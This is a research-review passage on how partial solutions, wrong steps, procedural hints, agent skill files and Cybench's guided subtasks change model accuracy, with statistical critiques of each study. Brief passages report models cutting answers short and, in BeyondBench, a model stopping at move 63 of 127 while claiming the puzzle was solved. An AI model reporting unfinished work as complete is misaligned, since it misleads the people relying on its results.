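The exact number of attempts is uncertain. Yang and colleagues report 32 attempts per problem and an average accuracy of 0.098% unaided and 1.56% after the correction. But solving 40 of 334 problems in 32 attempts each requires an average accuracy of at least 0.37%. The unaided figures would fit if there were about 120 attempts or more per problem. If only the unaided test had that many, the model had more chances to succeed without the correction than with it, and the correction helped more than the difference of 40 problems suggests.

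## Which steps carry the help, and what wrong steps do

In *InT*, a single corrected step raised the number of hard problems that the model solved from 40 to 80. To find out which parts of a solution help, other experiments have added it piece by piece or given only certain intermediate results. The effect of a wrong step matters too, because hints can contain mistakes, especially if a model wrote them.

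### Pieces of a reasoning chain

*Hint Tuning* aimed to make reasoning models write less, so it measured how much of their reasoning was necessary. It took the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking's solution to each problem and split the reasoning into pieces wherever the model wrote something like "wait", "hmm" or "hold on". It then gave the first k pieces to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a related chat model, and looked for the smallest k at which the chat model answered correctly.

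On three sets of 30 competition problems, the chat model solved 36% to 50% without any of the reasoning. The team reports that part of the reasoning made another 23% to 33% solvable, and the full reasoning 33% to 60%. It is unclear whether the last two ranges are shares of all problems or only of those the model had failed. On a larger set of 1,003 problems, the model solved 357 without help and 264 with part of the reasoning, and the other 382 needed all of it or stayed unsolved. Part of the reasoning was therefore enough for 41% of the 646 problems the model had not solved alone.

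Of the problems that needed help, 90% had their first success within the first 25 pieces. In the larger set, the median successful opening was 215 tokens long, while the full reasoning for the 382 hardest problems had a median length of 14,894 tokens. The team concludes that the early pieces point the model in the right direction and that it can do the rest.

Some of these successes may have been luck, as with the shortest working prefixes in *POPE*. An opening of 215 tokens has room for little more than restating the problem and naming an approach. Each added piece also gives the model another attempt. Even if the pieces don't help, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 72% chance of at least one success in 25 attempts.

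### Whether more help can hurt

On only 25% to 32% of the problems, every prefix longer than the first successful one also worked. On the rest, some longer prefixes failed. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model that solves a problem with some help will also solve it with more.

Some failures after a first success could be due to chance, so they do not yet show that extra pieces lower accuracy. If a model has an independent 95% chance of success at each of the 20 prefix lengths after its first success, its chance of succeeding at all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Nearly two thirds of such problems would count as cases where success did not persist, even though no piece lowered accuracy.

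There are still good reasons to expect some harm, because the pieces came from a model's reasoning, which can include mistakes, and not from a checked solution. Reasoning models often write "wait" when they are about to correct an error, so a prefix cut at that point may end with the error. Some of the chains also lead to a wrong answer. The reasoning model averages 39.4% on HMMT 2025, one of the three competitions, so most complete chains on that test would reach a wrong answer unless the team removed them. A longer prefix of a wrong chain doesn't give more help.

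*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) sampled new continuations from the last valid step of failed reasoning chains. Some problems stayed unsolved, but on others a new continuation reached the right answer. Because results can vary this way, a single attempt can't show that a particular part of a worked solution lowers accuracy. An evaluator needs many attempts with that part and many without it. With 100 of each and accuracy near 50%, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

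### Answers to earlier questions

*H2R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) used 151 exam problems. Each defines a new concept and has three questions of increasing difficulty. The third usually requires a proof, and the first two prepare for it.

One problem concerns sequences of distinct points on an 8 × 8 grid, where each move is 3 units along one axis and 4 along the other. Question 1 asks which point can follow (3, 3). Question 2 asks whether (3, 2) and (4, 4) can both appear in a sequence that starts in an outer column (1, 2, 7 or 8) and alternates between outer and inner columns (3 to 6). Question 3 asks for a proof that no sequence contains all 64 points.

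The answer to question 1 is (6, 7) or (7, 6), which hardly helps with the proof. The answer to question 2 is no. Every jump changes x + y by 1 or 7, so the sum alternates between odd and even. Both points are in inner columns, so both would have to come at even positions in the sequence, but their sums are 5 and 8. This argument is most of the proof for question 3. A jump from an outer column always lands in an inner one, so a sequence through all 64 points would have to alternate between outer and inner columns, with at most one exception.

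Across eight models, the correct solution to question 1 raised accuracy on question 3 by an average of 5.5 points, with gains from 2.8 to 13.8. The correct solution to question 2 raised it by an average of 8.0 points, with gains from 0.7 to 17.4. The difference between the averages is about four problems per model and fits the example, in which the nearer result contributes much more to the solution. The gains are unlikely to come from copying, because a proof question already states its conclusion.

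All eight models did better with solutions to both questions than with a solution to either one alone, even though the single solutions were correct and the pair, written by a stronger model, sometimes contained errors. Replacing the pair with correct human solutions raised accuracy further.

To see how the errors affected accuracy, Tu and colleagues sorted the problems by whether the supplied answers were right. The table shows the accuracy of Alibaba's chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on question 3, in per cent.

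| | Answer 2 right | Answer 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 right | 57.1 | 38.1 |
| Answer 1 wrong | 33.3 | 23.8 |

The team concludes that errors in question 1 do more damage than errors in question 2. But all four figures are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that each group had about 21 problems, so the difference between 33.3% and 38.1% may come from a single problem.

The 33-point gap between two right answers and two wrong ones probably overstates the harm as well. According to the paper's appendix, the supplied answers were more likely to be right on easier problems, particularly if the model had written them itself. When the same model received correct solutions to both questions on every problem, its accuracy was only about 30%, lower than in three of the four groups. A fair test would use the same problems with a right answer supplied in one run and a wrong one in another.

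The team also trained models with these solutions in the prompt and tested them without any. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then solved 41.3% of 46 new problems after training with correct solutions in the right order, and 26.1% after training with the same solutions in reverse order and without their labels. It solved 21.7% after training with solutions to unrelated problems and 19.6% after training without hints. At least in training, the help depended on relevant content and on how the steps were organised.

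### Hints from large and small models

In most uses, nobody has a correct solution from which to write the hints. *HintMR* compares three hint writers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote hints using the reference solution, and people checked and rewrote them. The other two worked without the solution. Both were versions of DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, one fine-tuned on hints for 101 olympiad problems and one without that fine-tuning. The solving model received one hint at a time and extended its work after each. The table shows accuracy in per cent on 75 olympiad-style problems and 74 problems from MATH.

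| Problems and solving model | No hints | GPT-5.2 | Small, tuned | Small, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.7 | 78.7 | 58.7 | 36.0 |
| Olympiad, distilled 7B | 44.0 | 69.3 | 60.0 | 42.7 |
| Olympiad, distilled 8B | 42.7 | 68.0 | 45.3 | 26.7 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 75.7 | 85.1 | 79.7 | 54.1 |
| MATH, distilled 7B | 64.9 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 68.9 |
| MATH, distilled 8B | 52.7 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 52.7 |

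Hints from the untuned model lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 11 points on the olympiad problems and by 22 on MATH. The method may make bad hints especially harmful. As the team describes it, the solving model gets the problem only with the first hint, and later prompts contain only its own work and the next hint, so an early misreading would be hard to correct.

The tuned model's hints helped in every row of the table, though the model itself solved only 38.7% of the olympiad problems, fewer than any of the three solving models. A model can therefore write useful hints for models that are better at solving the problems. GPT-5.2's advantage is harder to interpret because it could come from any of three things: the larger model, its access to the solution and the human editing.

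Even the tuned model's hints could do harm. When the tuned model tried 15 problems from the 2025 AIME eight times each, it was right in 11 of 120 attempts (9.2%) without hints and in none with its own hints, although a few problems could account for all 11 correct answers. This contradicts the team's statement that the hints never lowered performance on that exam.

Short responses help explain the low unaided scores in *HintMR* on the 2024 AIME. Without hints, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model averaged only 929 tokens per response. In *Hint Tuning*, the same model averaged 12,959 tokens and scored 53.8%, so something in the *HintMR* set-up seems to have cut its reasoning short.

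### A wrong result after correct steps

Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, tested what happens when the steps are right but the result is wrong. They had DeepSeek-R1 solve a problem, changed one or more digits in its results, and put the altered reasoning after the same question in a new prompt, which presented it as the model's own previous thought. They tested R1, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao, using only problems that each model could solve unaided.

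In one case, the problem was 38,697,082 × 4,133,991, which is 159,973,388,714,262. The team changed a single digit, making the result one million too large. R1 then worked through the multiplication correctly until the last addition,

159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082,

and gave the altered number as the sum. A reader who saw only the response would find a full calculation and might assume that it had produced the answer.

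To measure the effect, Cui and colleagues defined a compromising rate,

r = D / (2D − A),

where D is the number of digits they changed and A is the number of changed digits that appear in the model's answer. If the model adopts none of them, r is 0.5, and if it adopts all of them, r is 1. With one changed digit, an average of 0.75 therefore means that half of the answers were compromised. The team set r to 2 for answers with more wrong digits than it had changed.

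On word problems with one changed digit, the average rate was 1.00 for R1, Kimi and Doubao, 0.67 for o1 and 0.50 for o3-mini. R1 thus always adopted the wrong digit and o3-mini never did. Telling R1 that its earlier thought was wrong and should be ignored lowered the rate only to 0.83. The rate fell to 0.50 when the team wrote the opening of R1's response for it, rejecting the previous result and promising to start again.

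These figures come from only six word problems, and on three of them R1 stopped without answering. R1 also tended to stop when the team gave it back its own unaltered reasoning, so the wrong digits did not cause the stops. An average of 0.83 over the remaining three problems means R1 adopted the wrong digit in two of them.

The models were generally less likely to adopt a wrong result when more of its digits were wrong. In one response, a model pointed out that its total differed from the supplied one by $3,000 and kept its own. Removing the self-questioning passages from the altered reasoning also lowered the adoption rate on additions, from 0.875 to 0.5. Those passages may have made the wrong result look already checked. R1 spent much less time on a problem when the prompt contained a result, which suggests that it checked the supplied number only briefly.

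### Wrong turns in the middle of the reasoning

Later tests put the bad text directly into the model's reasoning, as if the model had just written it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, did this with five of DeepSeek's distilled models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on questions in mathematics, science and programming. The inserted text was a complete but wrong solution to the question, a solution to a slightly different question, or text about something unrelated.

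Accuracy fell with every kind of text, by up to 92% of its original value. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a wrong solution, or after a full solution to the altured question, raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but only to at most half its normal level. An instruction to look for mistakes had almost no effect.

The models could often identify bad text that they went on to follow. When asked whether a passage addressed the right question, the larger models almost always identified unrelated passages. Yet in 28 of 30 failures that Yang and colleagues examined, the 70-billion-parameter model continued with the unrelated topic. In 29 of the 30, it reconsidered at least once, but only checked details of the wrong problem.

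In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) took 200 mathematics problems that 15 models had each solved in all eight attempts, and interrupted each model's reasoning with the start of its reasoning about another problem. The models recovered and solved the original problem in 74.9% of cases on average, but recovery had no clear relation to ability. AM-Thinking-32B, the strongest of the 15 in mathematics, recovered in 33.4% of cases, while the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B recovered in 98.4%. The point of interruption also mattered a great deal.

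Interruptions at the beginning did the most damage. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model recovered in 21.0% of cases when the foreign text came first and in 90.5% when it came after 60% of the reasoning. Models usually begin by restating the question, and when the researchers left the model's own first paragraph in place, recovery from the earliest interruption rose to 74.5%. A restatement adds no information, but it seems to keep the model on the right problem. This may partly explain why such short openings helped in *Hint Tuning*.

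Any inserted text can disturb a model a little, so tests of wrong steps should also insert harmless text for comparison. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), inserting random text into the distilled 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning gave robustness scores of 0.87 to 0.88 on science questions, regardless of where the text was inserted. If a score of 1 means that no answers were lost, an evaluator should attribute only losses well above 13% to the content of a wrong step.

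These later tests used only open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Yang's team could not run the test on o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the developers do not let users edit the models' reasoning.

### Telling use of the steps from copying

If the prompt contains the final result, a high score with help may show only that the model can find the result there. An evaluator can test for this by removing the result, changing a number in the problem or supplying a wrong last step. The table applies these tests to the problem of finding the remainder when 3¹⁰⁰ is divided by 7. In every row, the prompt lists the remainders of successive powers of 3 (3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, repeating) and states that 100 = 16 × 6 + 4.

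| Test | Question | Last line of the solution in the prompt | Answer from the steps | Copied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3¹⁰⁰ | "The fourth number in the list: 4." | 4 | 4 |
| Result removed | 3¹⁰⁰ | "The fourth number in the list." | 4 | Nothing to copy |
| Number changed | 3¹⁰¹ | "The fourth number in the list: 4." | 5 | 4 |
| Wrong last step | 3¹⁰⁰ | "The fourth number in the list: 6." | 4 | 6 |

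The simplest way to test whether the steps themselves help is to remove the answer, but the evaluator has to search the whole text for it, because reasoning models often state an answer long before they finish. Li and Goyal took problems that a model had solved in at most one of eight attempts and started its reasoning with 20% to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning. On mathematics problems, ten models reached the right answer in 26.7% of cases on average, but 18.6% of the supplied texts already contained that answer.

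Subtracting these figures leaves 8.1 points, the least the models can have scored without an answer to copy. The true figure is higher if they sometimes rejected a correct answer in the text, and Li and Goyal report that they often did. The 8.1 points don't measure the gain, though, because the selected problems include some that a model had solved once in eight attempts, and the comparison has no new unaided attempts.

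On programming problems, the researchers also ended the reasoning right after the supplied text, so the model had to answer at once. With the longer texts, most models did as well or better this way than when they could keep reasoning. Further reasoning did not help these models, and it sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The test is useful even when the text doesn't state the answer word for word, because some models can work out an answer from an out-of-order reasoning chain.

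Changing the numbers in a problem tests whether the model can adapt the method. One of the problems that Yang's team used gives a polynomial p of degree 5 with p(n) = n/(n² − 1) for n = 2 to 7 and asks for p(8), which is 3/56. The inserted reasoning was for a version with degree 3, n = 2 to 5 and p(6), whose answer is 1/15. A model that copied instead of adapting the method would therefore answer 1/15. The method must still be valid after the change. The evaluator should count how often the old answer appears, not just how often the model is wrong, because a model can also fail by making a new mistake.

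A wrong last step gives the most direct estimate of copying. Suppose that a model copies the supplied result in a share c of its attempts and otherwise answers correctly with probability u. Its accuracy is then

c + (1 − c)u with the correct result, and (1 − c)u with the wrong one.

The difference between the two accuracies is c, the share of attempts in which the model copies the supplied result. If accuracy is 90% with the correct result and 40% with the wrong one, the model copied in half of its attempts and solved 80% of the rest. The supplied wrong answer should then appear in about half of the responses to the prompts containing it. If it appears much less often, the wrong line has lowered accuracy in some other way, and the estimate of c is too high.

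This estimate depends on the wording of the prompt and the difficulty of the last step. If the prompt says that the solution is correct or is the model's own, the model may defer to it, as models did when they accepted a flawed puzzle solution labelled as correct. Reading the fourth number from a list is easy to check but a 15-digit product is not, so a model that copies the product may still work out the remainder itself.

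## A full procedure that the model only has to carry out

A procedural hint contains no answer to copy, so the model has to do every calculation itself, and some methods take hundreds or thousands of steps. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested such a case by giving reasoning models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The models failed at about the same puzzle size with the algorithm as without it.

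### The Tower of Hanoi test

The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes. All the disks start on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom, and the goal is to move the whole stack to the third peg. The player moves one disk at a time, always from the top of a stack, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one.

To move three disks, the player moves the two smaller ones to the middle peg (three moves), the largest to the third peg (one move), and the two smaller ones on top of it (three moves). The same plan works for any number of disks. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then

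M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1,

which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

The reasoning models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, a distilled 32-billion-parameter model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on. The team analysed 25 responses per model and puzzle size, and let Claude and the DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked each list of moves, accepting solutions longer than the minimum but marking a response wrong if it contained a single illegal move. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, and R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and none with nine.

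The team then added the recursive algorithm to the prompt as pseudocode, an outline of a program in near-ordinary language. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. This surprised Shojaee and colleagues, because devising a solution should take much more computation than following one. They concluded that reasoning models have trouble both finding logical steps and carrying them out.

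The prompt made the algorithm optional, so some models may have ignored it. The team also found no improvement on a second puzzle, Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers on a line swap sides. But the algorithm for that puzzle leaves all the searching to the model, which has to try possible moves and backtrack from dead ends. This result is therefore weak evidence about following a procedure.

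### Output limits, shortened answers and strict scoring

In the same month, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test mainly measured how much text the models could or would write. At about 10 tokens per move, the move list takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13, which is over the token limit. Shojaee's team has since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the list for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit.

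Lawsen argues that the models choose to stop early on the smaller puzzles. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move usually comes early, at around move 100 of 1,023 with ten disks and around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight. This makes a real mistake likely, but it doesn't rule out that the models shortened their answers. If a model wrote the first 100 moves, skipped the middle and added the ending, the checking program would probably find an illegal move at the gap.

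*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. Each new prompt started from the position the model had just reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the need for long answers cannot be the whole cause. This version adds a difficulty, because the model has to work out how to continue from a half-finished position. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with as few as four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without reaching the goal.

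Some failures are clearly mistakes. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi attempt by Qwen3-4B with reasoning off. The first 22 moves were correct, but on move 23 the model put disk 5 on a peg that held the smaller disk 3. It continued with invalid moves, then stopped at move 63 of the required 127 and stated that all the disks had reached the goal.

Lawsen also objects to scoring that allows no errors. A model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time has less than a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. Shojaee's team responded by running R1 at temperature zero. The collapse then came at eight disks instead of nine, so random sampling was not the main cause. But a model at temperature zero still makes a mistake whenever a wrong token is the most probable one, so the experiment does not answer the general point that small errors add up.

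Lawsen was right about another puzzle in the paper, River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river under restrictions on who may be together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet Shojaee and colleagues originally counted these cases as failures. They have since removed them and point out that accuracy mostly collapses at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela's team found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could reliably solve the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. Solution length is therefore a poor guide to which of two puzzles is harder.

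### Knowing a method and carrying it out

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) distinguishes planning, or deciding what steps to take, from execution, or carrying them out. A procedural hint supplies the plan. If the model already has the plan, the hint adds little, and any remaining failures occur in execution.

Reasoning models seem to know how to solve the Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen asked several of them, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. The responses took fewer than 5,000 tokens. The algorithm is famous, so the models may have remembered it, but that would still explain why adding it to the prompt made so little difference.

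To see how a model can know a method and still fail, suppose it carries out each step correctly with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one. The chance that all N steps are correct is pᴺ. For ten disks and 99.9% accuracy per step, this is

0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36.

The table gives the chance of a perfect solution, in per cent, for different accuracies per step.

| Accuracy per step | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255) | 10 disks (1,023) | 12 disks (4,095) |
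|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73 | 8 | 0.003 | under 0.001 |
| 99.9% | 97 | 77 | 36 | 2 |
| 99.99% | 99.7 | 97 | 90 | 66 |

This calculation assumes that the model knows the method perfectly, so a description of the method can raise the 36% only if it makes the steps more reliable. Greater reliability helps a great deal at a given size, but each extra disk doubles the number of moves. If the error rate falls to a tenth, the model can manage solutions about ten times as long, which is only three more disks.

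The calculation shows that a small error rate is enough to cause failure, but it doesn't closely match the errors models actually make. If the first mistake with ten disks typically comes around move 100, the error rate is roughly 1% per move. At that rate, Claude would fail more than a quarter of the five-disk puzzles, yet it solved nearly all of them.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the formula for independent errors fits poorly. They propose that tiny inaccuracies in how a model picks out the relevant earlier text build up, and that the model writes a wrong token once their sum crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers. One, r, reflects the amount of noise, and the other, q, is roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

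accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for 50 steps, 63% for 100 and 22% for 200. Independent errors that also gave 63% for 100 steps would give 79% for 50 and 40% for 200. Accumulating errors can therefore leave accuracy almost perfect on short tasks and then make it drop steeply, which looks like a sudden collapse of reasoning.

Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on the Tower of Hanoi with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1. They asked for the first c moves of the ten-disk solution and shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorized solution would not work. The prompt contained a simple rule for choosing the disk: write the number of the move in binary and find the last 1. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still fell steeply as c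 grew, and the formula fitted the results well. The experiment had no version without the rule, so it shows that models still make errors when given a full procedure but doesn't measure how much the procedure helped.

### Long execution without a puzzle

Sinha and colleagues removed the need for planning. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. The prompts then named words from the list, and the model had to look up their numbers and keep a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But when the models answered without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 steps in more than half of its runs.

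Accuracy on individual steps also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the team edited the record of the model's earlier answers. Models without reasoning made more mistakes when this record contained more wrong totals, even at the same point in the task. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not show this effect.

The team also measured how many steps a model could carry out in one response with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the errors were independent, the accuracy per step would be about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8%. Differences in accuracy per step that would hardly show on a short test therefore greatly affect how long a task a model can finish.

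### The same puzzle in small steps, and with code

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return a single move and the resulting position.

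For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. If only one wrong answer competes with the right one and errors are independent, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ),

where p is the accuracy of a single answer and k is the required lead. The model's error rate on short answers was about one in 1,000. With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of a perfect solution is about 99.9%. Without voting, it would be practically zero.

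The strategy was the one models most often suggest when the prompt doesn't include one. The success came from breaking up the task and checking each step, which fits the view that execution was the obstacle. But the whole system should get the credit, since a program outside the model passed the position from one prompt to the next and counted the votes.

A model that can write and run code can avoid the problem, because a computer executes a correct program reliably. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools on purpose. They compare the test to an exam in which students integrate by hand, since the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether they understand the method. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a correct program is also evidence that the model knows the method. A test without code does measure how reliably the model can carry out a long series of steps itself,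 which still matters for work that is hard to turn into a program.

Newer models probably still collapse, but on larger puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such limits on nine puzzles for a group of models that includes GPT-5 Pro.

### When a written strategy helps

On other tasks, a written procedure brought large gains. In *Bridging the Reasoning Gap*, Borro, Riddle and colleagues (2025) used 50 BlocksWorld problems, in which the model must rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order. Each problem had five or six blocks and a shortest solution of 16 to 18 actions. The table shows the share of problems that OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 solved on the first attempt.

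| Model and strategy | Solved, % |
|---|---|
| o1-mini, no strategy | 30 |
| o1-mini, three strategies written by o1 | 32, 50 and 56 |
| o1-mini, strategy written by the researchers | 98 |
| o1, no strategy | 88 |

The researchers' strategy is to put every block on the table and then build the required tower from the bottom up. This can take a few more actions than the shortest solution, but the model no longer has to search for a clever order. In the usual version of the puzzle, picking up a block and putting it down count as two actions, so a six-block puzzle never needs more than 20. At 99.9% accuracy per action, a model would get all 20 right 98% of the time.

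The Tower of Hanoi result differed so much because the models already knew that method and had far more steps to carry out. On BlocksWorld, the smaller model evidently lacked a dependable method, and once it had one, it could easily carry it out. The researchers' strategy also cut o1-mini's reasoning by more than 4,000 tokens per problem.

A procedure can also make execution more reliable. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply long numbers by first turning them into polynomials, so that a power of x marked the place of each digit. This raised Flash's accuracy above that of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. The powers of x seem to have helped the model find the right digits at each step.

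The quality of the written procedure matters too. With one of o1's strategies, o1-mini solved only one more problem than it had without a strategy, although o1 itself could solve most of the problems. Repeated attempts also helped. After four more rounds on the unsolved problems, o1-mini had solved 68% without a strategy and an average of 90% with o1's strategies. Repeating the original prompt worked about as well as describing the error.

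### Skill files for agents

Software agents, models that can run commands and edit files, often receive written procedures as *skills*. A skill is a folder of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts, templates or reference material. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help on 87 professional tasks. Each of 18 combinations of a model and a harness (the software that connects the model to its files and tools) attempted each task three times with skills and three times without.

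Skills raised the average success rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The gain also depended on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Anthropic's Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source alternative. The table shows the results by type of task. The last column is the gain as a share of the gap between unaided accuracy and 100%.

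| Type of task | Tasks | Without skills, % | With skills, % | Gain, points | Gap closed, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0 | 70.8 | 28.8 | 50 |
| Media and content production | 5 | 23.3 | 47.4 | 24.1 | 31 |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5 | 48.4 | 18.9 | 27 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9 | 39.6 | 15.7 | 21 |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1 | 33.3 | 14.2 | 18 |
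| Office work | 14 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 12.6 | 21 |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6 | 49.2 | 11.6 | 19 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7 | 55.4 | 9.7 | 18 |

Difficulty does not explain the differences in gains. Finance tasks had the lowest unaided accuracy but gained only half as much as natural science tasks, which were among the easiest. The team thinks skills help most where the training data contain few examples of the necessary procedures, and least in fields such as software, which the data cover well. This fits the contrast between BlocksWorld and the Tower of Hanoi. However, there were only 5 to 16 tasks of each type, so a few unusual tasks could change how the types rank.

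Skills can contain more than a method, and the most helpful ones often included working scripts that do part of the execution. They also explained file formats that the scoring program required, so part of the gain may come from presenting the result correctly, as with some solved examples. With a skill, the success rate on one cybersecurity task rose from zero to 81.5%.

Success rates fell with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. The team attributed this to skills that prescribed a needlessly complicated process, replaced a better approach that the model would have used by itself, or relied on a program that the model could not debug. These explanations are plausible, but chance could easily produce losses this small. Each task had 54 attempts with skills and 54 without, so the largest loss, 7.4 points, amounts to four attempts.

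The longest skills helped least. Compact skills brought a gain of 19.0 points and standard-length ones 21.5, while the most exhaustive brought 0.7. The team did not test short and long skills on the same tasks, so the tasks with long ones may have been harder to help with.

Models did worse with skills they had written themselves. In three combinations, a model wrote skills for a task and then attempted it in a new session with only those skills. Success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Some of the skills contained confident mistakes, and in other cases the model never opened them.

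The average gain probably overstates what an ordinary user would see, because the SkillsBench team chose high-quality skills and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The score also depends on the benchmark version. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that the current set shares only 79 tasks with an earlier set of 86, and that some of those tasks have changed. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) describes another benchmark, SWE-Skills-Bench, which tests 49 public skills on about 565 software tasks, with and without the skill.

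## Benchmarks that report a guided and an unguided score

Some benchmarks supply help written for each task, whereas skill files give an agent a procedure for a whole type of task. These benchmarks report scores with and without the help. Both scores matter in tests of dangerous capabilities, because a model that fails alone may still succeed with an expert's help.

### Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 tasks from four professional security competitions. In each task, the contestant must find a secret string, called the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. The fastest human team took 2 minutes on the easiest task and almost 25 hours on the hardest.

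The team tested each model in two modes. In the unguided mode, the model received a description of the task, some files and access to a command line, and had to find the flag. In the guided mode, it answered a series of questions, called subtasks, about the same task, and the last question asked for the flag. The guided score counts only this last answer, so both scores measure how often the model found the flag. A separate subtask score gives the share of questions the model answered correctly.

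The questions hint at what to look for, and one question can reveal the answer to the one before. In one task with five questions, GPT-4o failed the second, which asked for the name of a file, but the third question contained that name. GPT-4o then answered the remaining questions correctly and found the flag, which it had failed to find unguided. It therefore received full credit in the guided score and four fifths in the subtask score.

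The table shows the results in per cent, with one attempt per task.

| Model | Unguided | Guided | Difference, points | Subtask score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5 | 15.0 | −2.5 | 43.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 17.5 | +5.0 | 28.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0 | 12.5 | +2.5 | 36.8 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5 | 15.0 | +7.5 | 20.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5 | 5.0 | −2.5 | 15.2 |
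| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5 | 5.0 | −2.5 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0 | 7.5 | +2.5 | 8.2 |

Guidance raised the scores of four models and lowered those of three. The average gain was 1.25 points, or half a task. The first version of the paper, which had subtasks for only 17 of the 40 tasks, reported an average gain of 3.2 points.

Each of the three losses is a difference of one task, so they could easily be due to chance. The team also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts at each task and counted the best one, using four ways of connecting the models to their tools. In these eight comparisons, the guided score was never lower than the unguided one, and the average gain was 4.1 points.

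The guided mode's step limit could also have caused some losses. A model could take up to 15 steps on an unguided task, but only five on each question in the guided mode. On a task with five questions, it had 25 steps in total but only five for the last question. The difference between the scores therefore reflects the step limits as well as the questions.

The effect of guidance is clearer in the difficulty of the tasks that models solved. Without guidance, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. With guidance, GPT-4o solved one that had taken 52 minutes, and with three attempts Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one that had taken just over two hours.

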